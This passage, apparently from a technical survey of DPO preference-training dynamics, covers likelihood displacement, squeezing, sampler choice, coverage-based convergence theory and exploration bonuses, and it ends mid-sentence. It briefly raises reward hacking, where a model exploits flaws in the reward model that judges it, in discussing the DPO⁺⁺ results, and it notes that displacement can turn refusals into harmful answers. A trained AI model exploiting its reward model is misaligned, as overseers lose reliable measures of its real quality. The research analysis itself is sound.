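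The example fits a choice between tokens, or between types of answer, better than a choice between whole texts, because any long text has a tiny probability, even under the model that wrote it. Per token, the difference between sources is much smaller than in the example. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) measured it for Baichuan2-33B in *3D-Properties*. The geometric mean of the token probabilities was about 0.70 for rejected responses that the model wrote itself and 0.32 for those from a Qwen model. Another model's response probably consists mostly of tokens that Baichuan2 could easily have written, with a few that it would almost never have chosen.

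### When the chosen response becomes less likely too

Likelihood displacement, which Song and colleagues saw in their simulation, is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) distinguishes benign displacement, in which the probability moves to equally good responses, from catastrophic displacement, in which it moves to much worse ones.

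Earlier work attributed the fall in the chosen response's probability during DPO to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. In every setting, the chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and mostly variants such as lowercase "yes" gained. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

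In a simplified model, training to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose that each token has a fixed position on a scale of agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Its logit is this position times a number $h$, plus a constant, and training can change only $h$. Raising $h$ by 1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which widens the margin between them as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities were initially 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", they become 53%, 46% and 1%, respectively.

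In a real model, $h$ is a long vector, called the hidden embedding, and each token has a vector of its own. The cause is the same. If the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, their difference points mostly away from what they have in common, and other tokens may lie further in that direction than the chosen one. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

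$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses. On UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, AlpacaFarm, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other measures of similarity did not. Displacement can also turn refusals into harmful answers in safety training.

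The analysis applies to both on-policy and off-policy pairs. Two answers from the same model often share much of their wording and structure, so training on a model's own responses could make displacement more likely in this respect.

Another argument, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews, concludes that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. It relies on the identity

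$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

Any change to the policy must lower the average log-probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. But that average includes responses that would be rejected, so the chosen ones can still gain probability if the others lose enough. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong in general. The argument is most convincing when developers have just fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses, because its outputs then resemble those responses.

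### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked where the lost probability goes. They started with what happens when a gradient step pushes down a single token $l$. With step size $\eta$, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad\text{for every other token } j$$

The step lowers the rejected token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table gives an example with four tokens and $\eta=1$.

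| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 59% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9.9% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Lowering D's probability frees almost none for the other tokens, yet A gains ten percentage points, almost all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens tend to lose more when the distribution is sharply peaked and the rejected token is unlikely. Lowering the probability of A, which the model often produces, instead makes B and C more likely.

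If every step has the same weight, drawing rejected tokens from the policy itself also avoids a systematic squeeze. Token $j$ is then rejected in a fraction $p_j$ of cases, and its average logit change is zero, though single steps still move the distribution. When the labels mark the worse candidates as rejected, the logit changes no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder reflects the labels. Similar cancellation helps explain why one online form of DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning.

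The calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. Where the chosen and rejected responses first differ, their tokens follow the same text, so the two pushes combine to change only those two tokens' logits, and squeezing disappears. After that point, each response has its own preceding text, so the pushes act in different contexts. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when these contexts are dissimilar, but leave a full analysis of the interaction to later work.

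Ren and Sutherland then tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response for 500 of the prompts. During off-policy DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrased versions of both all eventually became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in each chosen response. In one run this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, which means the model had become more confident in its top choices, whether or not they were good. This confidence may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

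More supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities fall faster during DPO, which fits the theory because the extra fine-tuning leaves the model's distribution more sharply peaked. Ren and Sutherland ran a more direct test by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and rejected responses, and another on the chosen responses alone. Before DPO, the model trained on both won 47% of comparisons with the other. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku, and squeezing was weaker. Both models used the same DPO pairs, so the result supports the claim that the rejected responses' starting probability matters. However, the model trained on both also saw twice as many examples during fine-tuning, which could account for some of the gain.

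Ren and Sutherland did not track on-policy DPO in language models, so their case for its advantage rests on theory and a small simulation. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that squeezing intensifies late in off-policy training because DPO has by then made the rejected responses very unlikely. The same should happen to a model's own responses, even though they start out likely, if training keeps reusing them.

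### Three instabilities and four kinds of pair

Yan and colleagues describe three related problems, which they call the 3D-properties. The likelihood of rejected responses drops drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing them, and probability disperses to responses that the dataset doesn't contain. The theory starts by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the chosen response and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one:

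$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi^-}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the chosen response has probability $\pi^+ = 0.5$ and the rejected one has probability $\pi^- = 0.01$, the gradient with respect to $\pi^-$ is 50 times as large as the gradient with respect to $\pi^+$. As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit when $\beta<1$, while the gradient for $\pi^+$ shrinks to zero. The two responses often share tokens, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one, and the lost probability moves to other responses.

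This imbalance depends on which variable the gradients are taken with respect to. The model computes probabilities from logits, and the DPO gradient formula shows that the two gradients are always equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities. Yan and colleagues find in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens are of similar size. They argue, but don't prove, that the problem still affects whole responses. They also contrast DPO with reward-model training, where the gradients on the two rewards are balanced, but the DPO gradients on the two *implicit* rewards are balanced in the same way. A more relevant difference is that a policy's probabilities must add up to one, whereas a reward model's scores need not.

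One simulation used a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Responses started with a probability of 0.12 to represent on-policy data or 0.02 to represent off-policy data. When both responses in a pair were on-policy, the best response reached a probability of about 0.6, and little probability went to unseen responses. Over longer training, the probability of the chosen responses rose at first and then declined.

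Yan and colleagues then compared the same four combinations on math problems. For the on-policy responses, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on the MATH dataset and on SuperCLUE-Math, a benchmark that the training data did not cover.

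| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Training on pairs from Baichuan2-33B gave the highest or tied-highest score in every column, though the advantage is small for the 33B model. All four kinds of pair improved that model's MATH score, and the 1.7-point gap between the best and worst is only modestly larger than the sampling error on 2,000 problems. But the two mixed combinations clearly reduced its SuperCLUE score, by about five and seven points. The separate benchmark scores are a better guide than the paper's combined averages, which weight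 the two benchmarks differently for the two models.

The results for the 13B model look stronger, but its "on-policy" responses came from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues reused them because the smaller model couldn't write enough good solutions, and they argue that the two models have similar outputs because they share training data. The 13B model did assign these responses higher probability than Qwen's, but its gains still came from a stronger model's responses. Response quality also varied with origin throughout the experiment, so the four combinations don't isolate the effect of either.

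Yan and colleagues attribute the best results to a slower fall in the likelihood of rejected responses. Their measurements for the 33B model fit this only partly:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen, before → after | Rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 |
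| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 |
| Dataset | Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 |

The average log-probability per token of the rejected responses fell least when both the chosen and rejected responses came from Baichuan2-33B, and the order of the four drops matches the order of the MATH scores. The 13B model shows no such pattern. Among its three other combinations, scores were best for the one with the largest drop and worst for the one with the smallest.

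Surprisingly, the chosen responses became less likely only when both responses came from Baichuan2-33B, which was also the most successful combination. The same was true of the 13B model. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that similarity within a pair causes displacement, since two solutions from one model are likely to be the most alike. The result also means that a small fall in the chosen response's likelihood doesn't reliably indicate that training has failed.

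### Changing the weights, the starting point or the push

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) keeps an existing dataset but gives more weight to pairs whose responses are more probable under the current policy, so that off-policy data act more like on-policy data. A pair's weight therefore depends on its source from the first step. Raw probabilities would make the weight of any long response almost zero, so a practical version has to average over tokens. If the weight were the product of the two responses' average token probabilities, Baichuan2-33B's own pairs would count about 5.5 times as much as pairs of dataset and Qwen solutions.

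Such weights reduce squeezing from rejected responses that the model would hardly ever write. They also weaken the pull towards a chosen response that is better than anything the model usually writes, though that response may be the most useful one in the dataset. Unlike generating new responses, reweighting can't add examples of mistakes that the model makes but the dataset lacks.

Razin and colleagues instead filter out pairs with high CHES scores. WPO would give a high weight to a pair of nearly identical answers from the model itself, but a similarity filter might remove that pair. Developers who want to limit both squeezing and displacement need rejected responses that the model is likely to write but that differ enough from the chosen ones.

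Other remedies keep the same sampled responses but weaken the push on rejected ones. Yan and colleagues tried a separate $\beta$ for each response in the pair. Lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.08 raised the 33B model's share of full marks from 29.9% to 30.1% on MATH and from 80.2% to 81.2% on SuperCLUE-Math. Both gains are too small to distinguish from chance. On a poetry task, performance worsened when they lowered the rejected response's $\beta$ further. They suspect that DPO then behaves too much like supervised fine-tuning.

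Work from 2025 and 2026 also focuses on the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already finds very unlikely. The DPO weight shrinks as the model separates the pair, but often not enough to suppress the gradient from these easy negatives. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* uses prior knowledge to weaken the downward push on rejected responses and reports much less squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* finds that this push makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that accounts for the curvature.

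Removing the downward push on rejected responses altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of chosen responses and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The part that raises chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its targets on familiar data. The part that lowers rejected responses had a clear effect on unfamiliar data later in training, and may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

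## Can a better sampler make DPO converge faster?

A sampler can speed up DPO by reducing the number of gradient steps or labelled pairs that training needs. Theorists usually study one at a time, so their convergence rates can measure different things. Shi and colleagues count steps and mostly assume an exact gradient, as if labels were unlimited. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* counts labelled pairs and assumes that training always finds the best fit to them.

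### Counting steps with an exact gradient

Shi and colleagues consider a single prompt, a finite set of responses with rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. The error on a pair is the gap between the true and the implicit difference in reward:

$$\delta(y,y')=\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)-\big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big)$$

Implicit rewards start at zero, so every error is at most 1 at first. The table gives the proven bound on the error after $T$ steps for three samplers.

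| Sampler | Limit on the error | Limit at $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $0.588^{T}$ | 0.07 |
| Mixed, using true rewards | $0.5^{\,2^T-1}$ | $5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Mixed, using implicit rewards | $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ |

With the uniform sampler, which gives every response the same chance of being drawn, DPO converges *linearly*, meaning that each step multiplies the error by a constant less than 1. With the mixed samplers, it converges *quadratically*, meaning that each step roughly squares the error and so roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

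The difference comes from the slope of the sigmoid. The gradient for a pair depends on the gap between the true and implied winning probabilities. When the error $\delta$ is small, this gap is approximately $\sigma'\delta$, where $\sigma'$ is the sigmoid's slope at the true difference in reward. The slope is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.197 for responses one unit apart in reward. Uniform sampling therefore corrects some errors more strongly than others, and in general no single learning rate removes them all.

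Suppose instead that the sampler draws each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'$. The slope then cancels, and every pair contributes the same multiple of its error, plus a remainder of order $\delta^2$. To see what one step does to $\delta(y,y')$, we add up the contributions from all $n$ possible rivals $y''$. Since $\delta(y,y'')-\delta(y',y'')=\delta(y,y')$ for every rival, the result is

$$\delta_{\text{new}}(y,y')=(1-cn)\,\delta(y,y')+O(\delta^2)$$

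where $c$ is proportional to the learning rate. Setting $c=1/n$ removes the linear term and leaves only the squared one.

A mixture of two kinds of pair produces the right proportions, because

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}$$

The constant 2 corresponds to pairs of uniform draws. The exponentials correspond to pairs in which one response is drawn with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, so one tends to be good and the other bad. Nobody knows the true rewards, so the practical version uses the policy's implicit rewards instead.

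In an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1, all implicit rewards are zero at the first step. The usable mixed sampler is therefore the same as the uniform one at that step, and both reduce the largest error from 1 to about 0.06. After the second step, the largest error is 0.0095 with uniform sampling and 0.0006 with the mixed sampler. After the third, it is 0.0016 with uniform sampling and about $7\times10^{-8}$ with the mixed sampler. Shi and colleagues use the same three rewards to prove that uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly near the optimum, for any learning rate up to twice the one they recommend.

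The mixed sampler hardly changes which pairs appear, drawing a pair one unit apart only 27% more often than a pair of equals. With an exact gradient, sampling probabilities only weight each pair's loss, so multiplying that loss by $1/\sigma'$ would work equally well.

Real training uses small batches, and their gradient noise removes most of this advantage. Shi and colleagues prove that if the noise has scale $s$ below 1/576, the mixed samplers reduce the typical error to $14s$ in about $\log(1/s)$ steps, which is a linear rate until the error reaches a level set by the noise. The version with implicit rewards also needs an extra step that rejects some extreme pairs. The paper has no matching lower bound for uniform sampling with noise, so nobody has proved that the mixed samplers are faster in that case, although they still outperformed it in simulations.

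### A mixed sampler for text

Uniform sampling over all possible texts would produce gibberish, so Shi and colleagues sample from the current policy instead. They justify this by showing that the policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most the average of $\delta(y,y')$ when $y$ comes from the ideal policy and $y'$ from the current one, so errors on responses that neither policy is likely to generate hardly matter.

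In the practical sampler, some pairs consist of two ordinary draws from the current policy. In the rest, the two responses come from

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$$

Developers can approximate $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ by mixing the policy's and reference's logits at each token. For $\pi_1$, they take 1.5 times the policy's logits minus half the reference's, and for $\pi_2$ they average the two. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 30% to 60%, and there is only one alternative. Then $\pi_1$ moves the probability further in the direction of training, to 74%, while $\pi_2$ moves it partway back, to 44%.

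Shi and colleagues compared this sampler with three others over three rounds of DPO, using prompts from Safe-RLHF (a safety dataset) and Iterative-Prompt (a collection made for iterative DPO). The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the trained model beat the reference model, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
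|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy (vanilla DPO) | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy (on-policy DPO) | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

The mixed sampler came first on both datasets, but on Iterative-Prompt its lead over on-policy DPO was smaller than the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the experiment tests how well each method fits that reward model. Human judges might not see the same improvement.

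The theory doesn't predict the largest gap in the table. Shi and colleagues' framework treats vanilla and on-policy DPO as uniform sampling with different base distributions, so both belong to the same class of convergence rates. But on-policy DPO gained 5.0 and 4.5 points over vanilla DPO, while the mixed sampler added only another 2.4 and 0.9. Which responses the sampler concentrates on seems to matter more than how it pairs them.

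### When does best-of-K strengthen the signal?

Kim and colleagues study best-of-K sampling in a model simple enough to solve. A prompt is a vector $x$, and a response is a single number. The correct answer is $w^{*\top}x$, and the reward is minus the squared distance between the response and that answer. The policy is a normal distribution with mean $w^\top x$, and training has to move $w$ to $w^*$.

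If each round of DPO reaches its optimum and the next round uses the result as its reference policy, the distance between $w$ and $w^*$ after $t$ rounds is

$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert=\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t s_0^2}\,\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert$$

where $s_0$ is the initial policy's standard deviation. With $\beta=0.1$ and $s_0=1$, 4.8% of the distance remains after one round and 0.5% after ten. This holds for every sampler that can produce all responses. The choice of sampler can only change how quickly gradient descent gets through each round.

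Kim and colleagues compare two ordinary draws with a pair made of the best of $K$ candidates and one further draw. A Bradley–Terry labeller then picks the winner, so the best candidate can still lose. Let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ be the distances of the two responses from the policy's mean, in standard deviations. At the start of a round, the size of the gradient is at most proportional to the average of $|\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2|$. The curvature of the loss, which also helps optimisation, is proportional to the average of $\epsilon_1^2$ plus 1. Working out their formulas for $K=8$ gives these values:

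| Pair | Gradient limit | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary draws | 1.13 | 2.0 |
| Best of 8, policy very far from the target | 1.55 | 3.4 |
| Best of 8, policy at the target | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Best-of-K is most useful early in training, because the policy is then far from the target and the best candidate lies in the tail nearest the target, well away from a typical draw. Once the policy is centred on the target, the best candidate lies near the mean, and the two responses in a pair are closer together than ordinary draws.

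Kim and colleagues are more optimistic about the gradient near the target because they give the average distance between two ordinary draws from a standard normal as $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56, when it is actually $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13. Their gradient result is also only an upper limit, because it averages the sizes of the gradients from individual pairs. Gradients from pairs with opposite labels partly cancel, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger step.

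In a simulation with 32-dimensional prompts, best-of-8 sampling moved $w$ towards $w^*$ faster per update than best-of-2 or ordinary sampling, and $w$ ended closer to $w^*$. A best-of-8 pair requires nine generated responses and an ordinary pair requires two, so the saving in total compute is smaller than the saving in updates.

### Better chosen responses in a language model

Kim and colleagues also tried improving the data for Tulu 3, a supervised fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their baseline was ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. For a second model, DPO⁺, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the starting model and replaced the chosen response whenever a reward model preferred one of the 16. For a third, DPO⁺⁺, they repeated the process with responses from DPO⁺ and continued training that model.

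DPO⁺ beat the baseline on 52.7% of held-out prompts, DPO⁺⁺ beat DPO⁺ on 52.1%, and DPO⁺⁺ beat the baseline on 58.6%. The last figure overstates the effect of the data because DPO⁺⁺ also had an extra round of training. DPO⁺⁺ won 54.1% of the time against a model trained for two rounds on the original pairs.

Even that figure comes from a favourable test, because the same reward model selected the new responses and decided the comparisons, scoring the best of eight responses from each model. On independent benchmarks, DPO⁺⁺ did worse than the baseline, scoring 68.6% against 76.2% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and 77.0% against 80.5% on the GSM8K maths problems. Kim and colleagues see no consistent evidence of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward model, but a drop of more than seven points on IFEval is hard to dismiss. DPO⁺ kept its scores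 on both benchmarks.

These experiments compare finished models and don't measure training speed. They support the idea that better chosen responses produce a policy with higher rewards, but they don't test the gradient and curvature formulas.

### How coverage improves from round to round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* offers an explanation for the gap between vanilla and on-policy DPO. It describes each response by a list of $d$ numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$, and considers policies of the form

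$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

The ideal policy's parameters $\theta^*$ are within distance $R$ of the starting point. Coverage measures how well the sampler represents the ideal policy's responses, and here it depends on features. If a feature varies a lot across the ideal policy's responses but hardly varies across the sampler's, coverage is poor and comparisons provide little information about that feature.

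Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant among policies within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. A lower constant is better, and 1 is a perfect match. $C(r)$ can be as high as $e^{2r}$, which is about 22,000 at $r = 5$ and 7.4 at $r = 1$. Moving towards $\theta^*$ can therefore make the next batch far more informative, which the paper calls the coverage improvement principle.

Leaving out constants, a round of DPO on $n$ fresh pairs changes the distance from $r_k$ to

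$$r_{k+1}\approx\sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{n}}$$

Suppose the policy starts at a distance of 5, coverage is as bad as $e^{2r}$, and each round has 10,000 pairs. The on-policy learner draws each batch from its latest policy, while the offline learner keeps collecting pairs from the original policy.

| Pairs so far | On-policy distance | Offline distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 20,000 | 0.044 | 1.05 |
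| 30,000 | 0.010 | 0.86 |

The offline learner would need about 200 million pairs to match the on-policy learner's third round. In this calculation, the on-policy learner trains only on its newest batch, so its advantage comes entirely from better coverage.

The formal results compare the number of pairs needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^*$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and writing $C$ for $C(R)$,

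$$n_{\text{offline}}\ge\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Poor coverage multiplies the number of pairs the offline learner needs at every level of precision. For the on-policy learner, it only adds pairs in each round, and the number of rounds grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The on-policy total still eventually grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, because estimating anything precisely from noisy labels takes that many samples. With $R=5$ and $C=22{,}000$, a precision of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million pairs offline and 86,000 on-policy, while a precision of 0.001 takes about 22 billion and 25 million. By then the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term dominates the on-policy total, and the offline learner continues to need about 900 times as many pairs as precision increases further.

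The offline bound is a worst-case bound. For some reference policies and targets, no method that learns only from the reference policy's responses can do better. If the responses come from another model, the bound depends on that model's coverage instead of the reference policy's. A dataset from a well-chosen outside model could therefore be better than the policy's own early samples.

The on-policy guarantee requires a first batch of roughly $C$ pairs. If the batch is smaller, the first update may not improve coverage. The theorem also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the ideal policy, and rewards within a fixed range. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage improves, the best plan is to start with large batches, shrink them as coverage improves, and finish with one large batch for precision. Developers more often use batches of equal size.

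### Choosing half the responses in advance

The same paper proposes a sampler that avoids the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds. It draws half of its data from the current policy and half from a fixed *optimal design*, a distribution chosen to make comparisons informative about every feature. In the earlier example, a sampler produced A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. If each response had its own feature, the optimal design would produce each one a third of the time.

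To construct the design, the method first finds, for each prompt, the distribution over responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response's reward relative to the average. It then subtracts that distribution's mean features from each response's features and solves a second design problem over all prompts and responses together. It keeps only the prompt frequencies from this second solution and combines them with the response distributions from the first step. A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that each problem has a solution whose worst-case uncertainty depends only on the number of features.

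In the first round, the designed half of the data gives a rough estimate that is reliable in every direction, so the resulting policy has good coverage. In the second round, responses from that policy refine the estimate where it matters. This requires about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, with no coverage constant.

For language models, this is still an existence result. The method needs a known list of features and a separate calculation for each prompt, over every response the model might give. The design also doesn't favour fluent text, so labellers could have to compare many bizarre responses. The paper doesn't test the design on a language model.

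### Does refreshing the responses help in practice?

The paper's first experiment does test ordinary on-policy DPO, training a Pythia model of about a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In each of five rounds, the on-policy version generated two new summaries per post, and a larger Pythia reward model labelled them. The off-policy version made five passes over the first round's data, so both versions began with the same labelled pairs. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO kept improving, while off-policy DPO levelled off after one pass and then got slightly worse. This held for both the reward score and the win rate judged by GPT-5 mini.

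The second experiment trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback's prompts, again with a reward model as the labeller. It also tested two *distillation* losses, which train on the reward model's scores instead of on win-or-lose labels. Preference distillation converts the difference between two responses' scores into a winning probability, while REBEL fits the difference itself. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%.

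| Loss | Off-policy | On-policy | Rounds or passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 45.4% | 3 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 44.0% | 3 |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 42.9% | 5 |

Training on refreshed responses scored higher than off-policy training with all three losses. DPO scored 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third on-policy rounds, so it overtook three passes of off-policy training in the second round. Its maths and general-knowledge scores also rose slightly, unlike those of DPO⁺⁺. REBEL's performance declined after its third round, an example of the instability that can appear over many rounds.

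In theory, distillation should converge faster than DPO because it removes label noise, but DPO had the highest length-controlled score. The experiments also don't test the predicted saving in labelled pairs. In the summarisation experiment, the on-policy runs made the same number of passes as the off-policy runs but used five times as many labelled pairs. The experiments show that new responses are more useful than repeated ones, which is a weaker claim than an exponential separation.

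### Responses the policy almost never writes

With on-policy sampling, DPO can't learn from a good response that the policy never produces. Suppose $\beta=0.05$ and one response has a reward one unit higher than all the others, but only a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. The ideal policy multiplies its relative probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which gives it a probability of more than 99%. But it takes a million samples from the reference policy, on average, to produce this response once, and until then DPO has no comparison that shows it is good.

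Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. Even with only two possible responses, there is a reference policy for which online DPO, collecting one new pair per round, probably stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is only 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ but 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The theorem applies only when $\beta$ is below about 0.087, so it doesn't cover the common setting of 0.1. It is consistent with the coverage analysis, which requires a large first batch, because both results describe how many samples it takes to find a rare response.

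Their remedy, XPO, makes two changes to online DPO. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. The loss also gains a term that rewards exploration:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ are the responses from the reference policy, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is a sum over all pairs collected so far. Minimising the extra term makes typical reference responses less likely, which leaves more probability for unusual ones. If an unusual response turns out to be bad, the next comparisons correct the mistake. This strategy, which theorists call *optimism*, treats uncertain options as if they were good, so that trying them either gains reward or provides information.

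The number of pairs XPO needs depends on *coverability*, which is coverage under the best possible sampler instead of the reference policy. Coverability is at most 2 in the two-response example, because a sampler could give each response a 50% chance. The guarantee avoids the factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but it assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss in each round. Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as $\beta$ falls, and exploration is most needed when $\beta$ is small.

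They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with XPO for three rounds. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, XPO scored 27.2% and iterative DPO scored 24.9%. XPO was slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first round. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these scores by three or four points, so the differences could be chance. A third model, from earlier work, was trained with plain DPO on the best and worst of eight responses, which took four times as many generated responses. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 23.1% on Arena-Hard.

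Some exploration bonuses don't work as intended. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) examines a bonus used by two methods that appeared at about the same time as XPO. The bonus favours reward functions under which the best policy would score highly. But adding the same constant to every response's reward also raises that score, without changing the policy. Li and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, training with the bonus leads to the same set of policies as training without it.

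They argue that a useful bonus must push harder on responses that earlier samplers rarely produced. XPO's extra term meets this condition because it pushes hardest against responses that the reference policy often produces. Li and colleagues design a family of bonuses that also meet it, and report that the best of them outperformed XPO and the other two methods.

### Interpolating between the policy and the reference

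*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a sampler much like Shi and colleagues' from a different starting point. DPO fits the recorded comparisons, while the actual goal is to maximise the RLHF objective $J$, and the gradients of the two generally point in different directions. PILAF chooses response pairs that align the two gradients.

Half of its pairs are two ordinary draws from the current policy. For the other half, the logits at each token are

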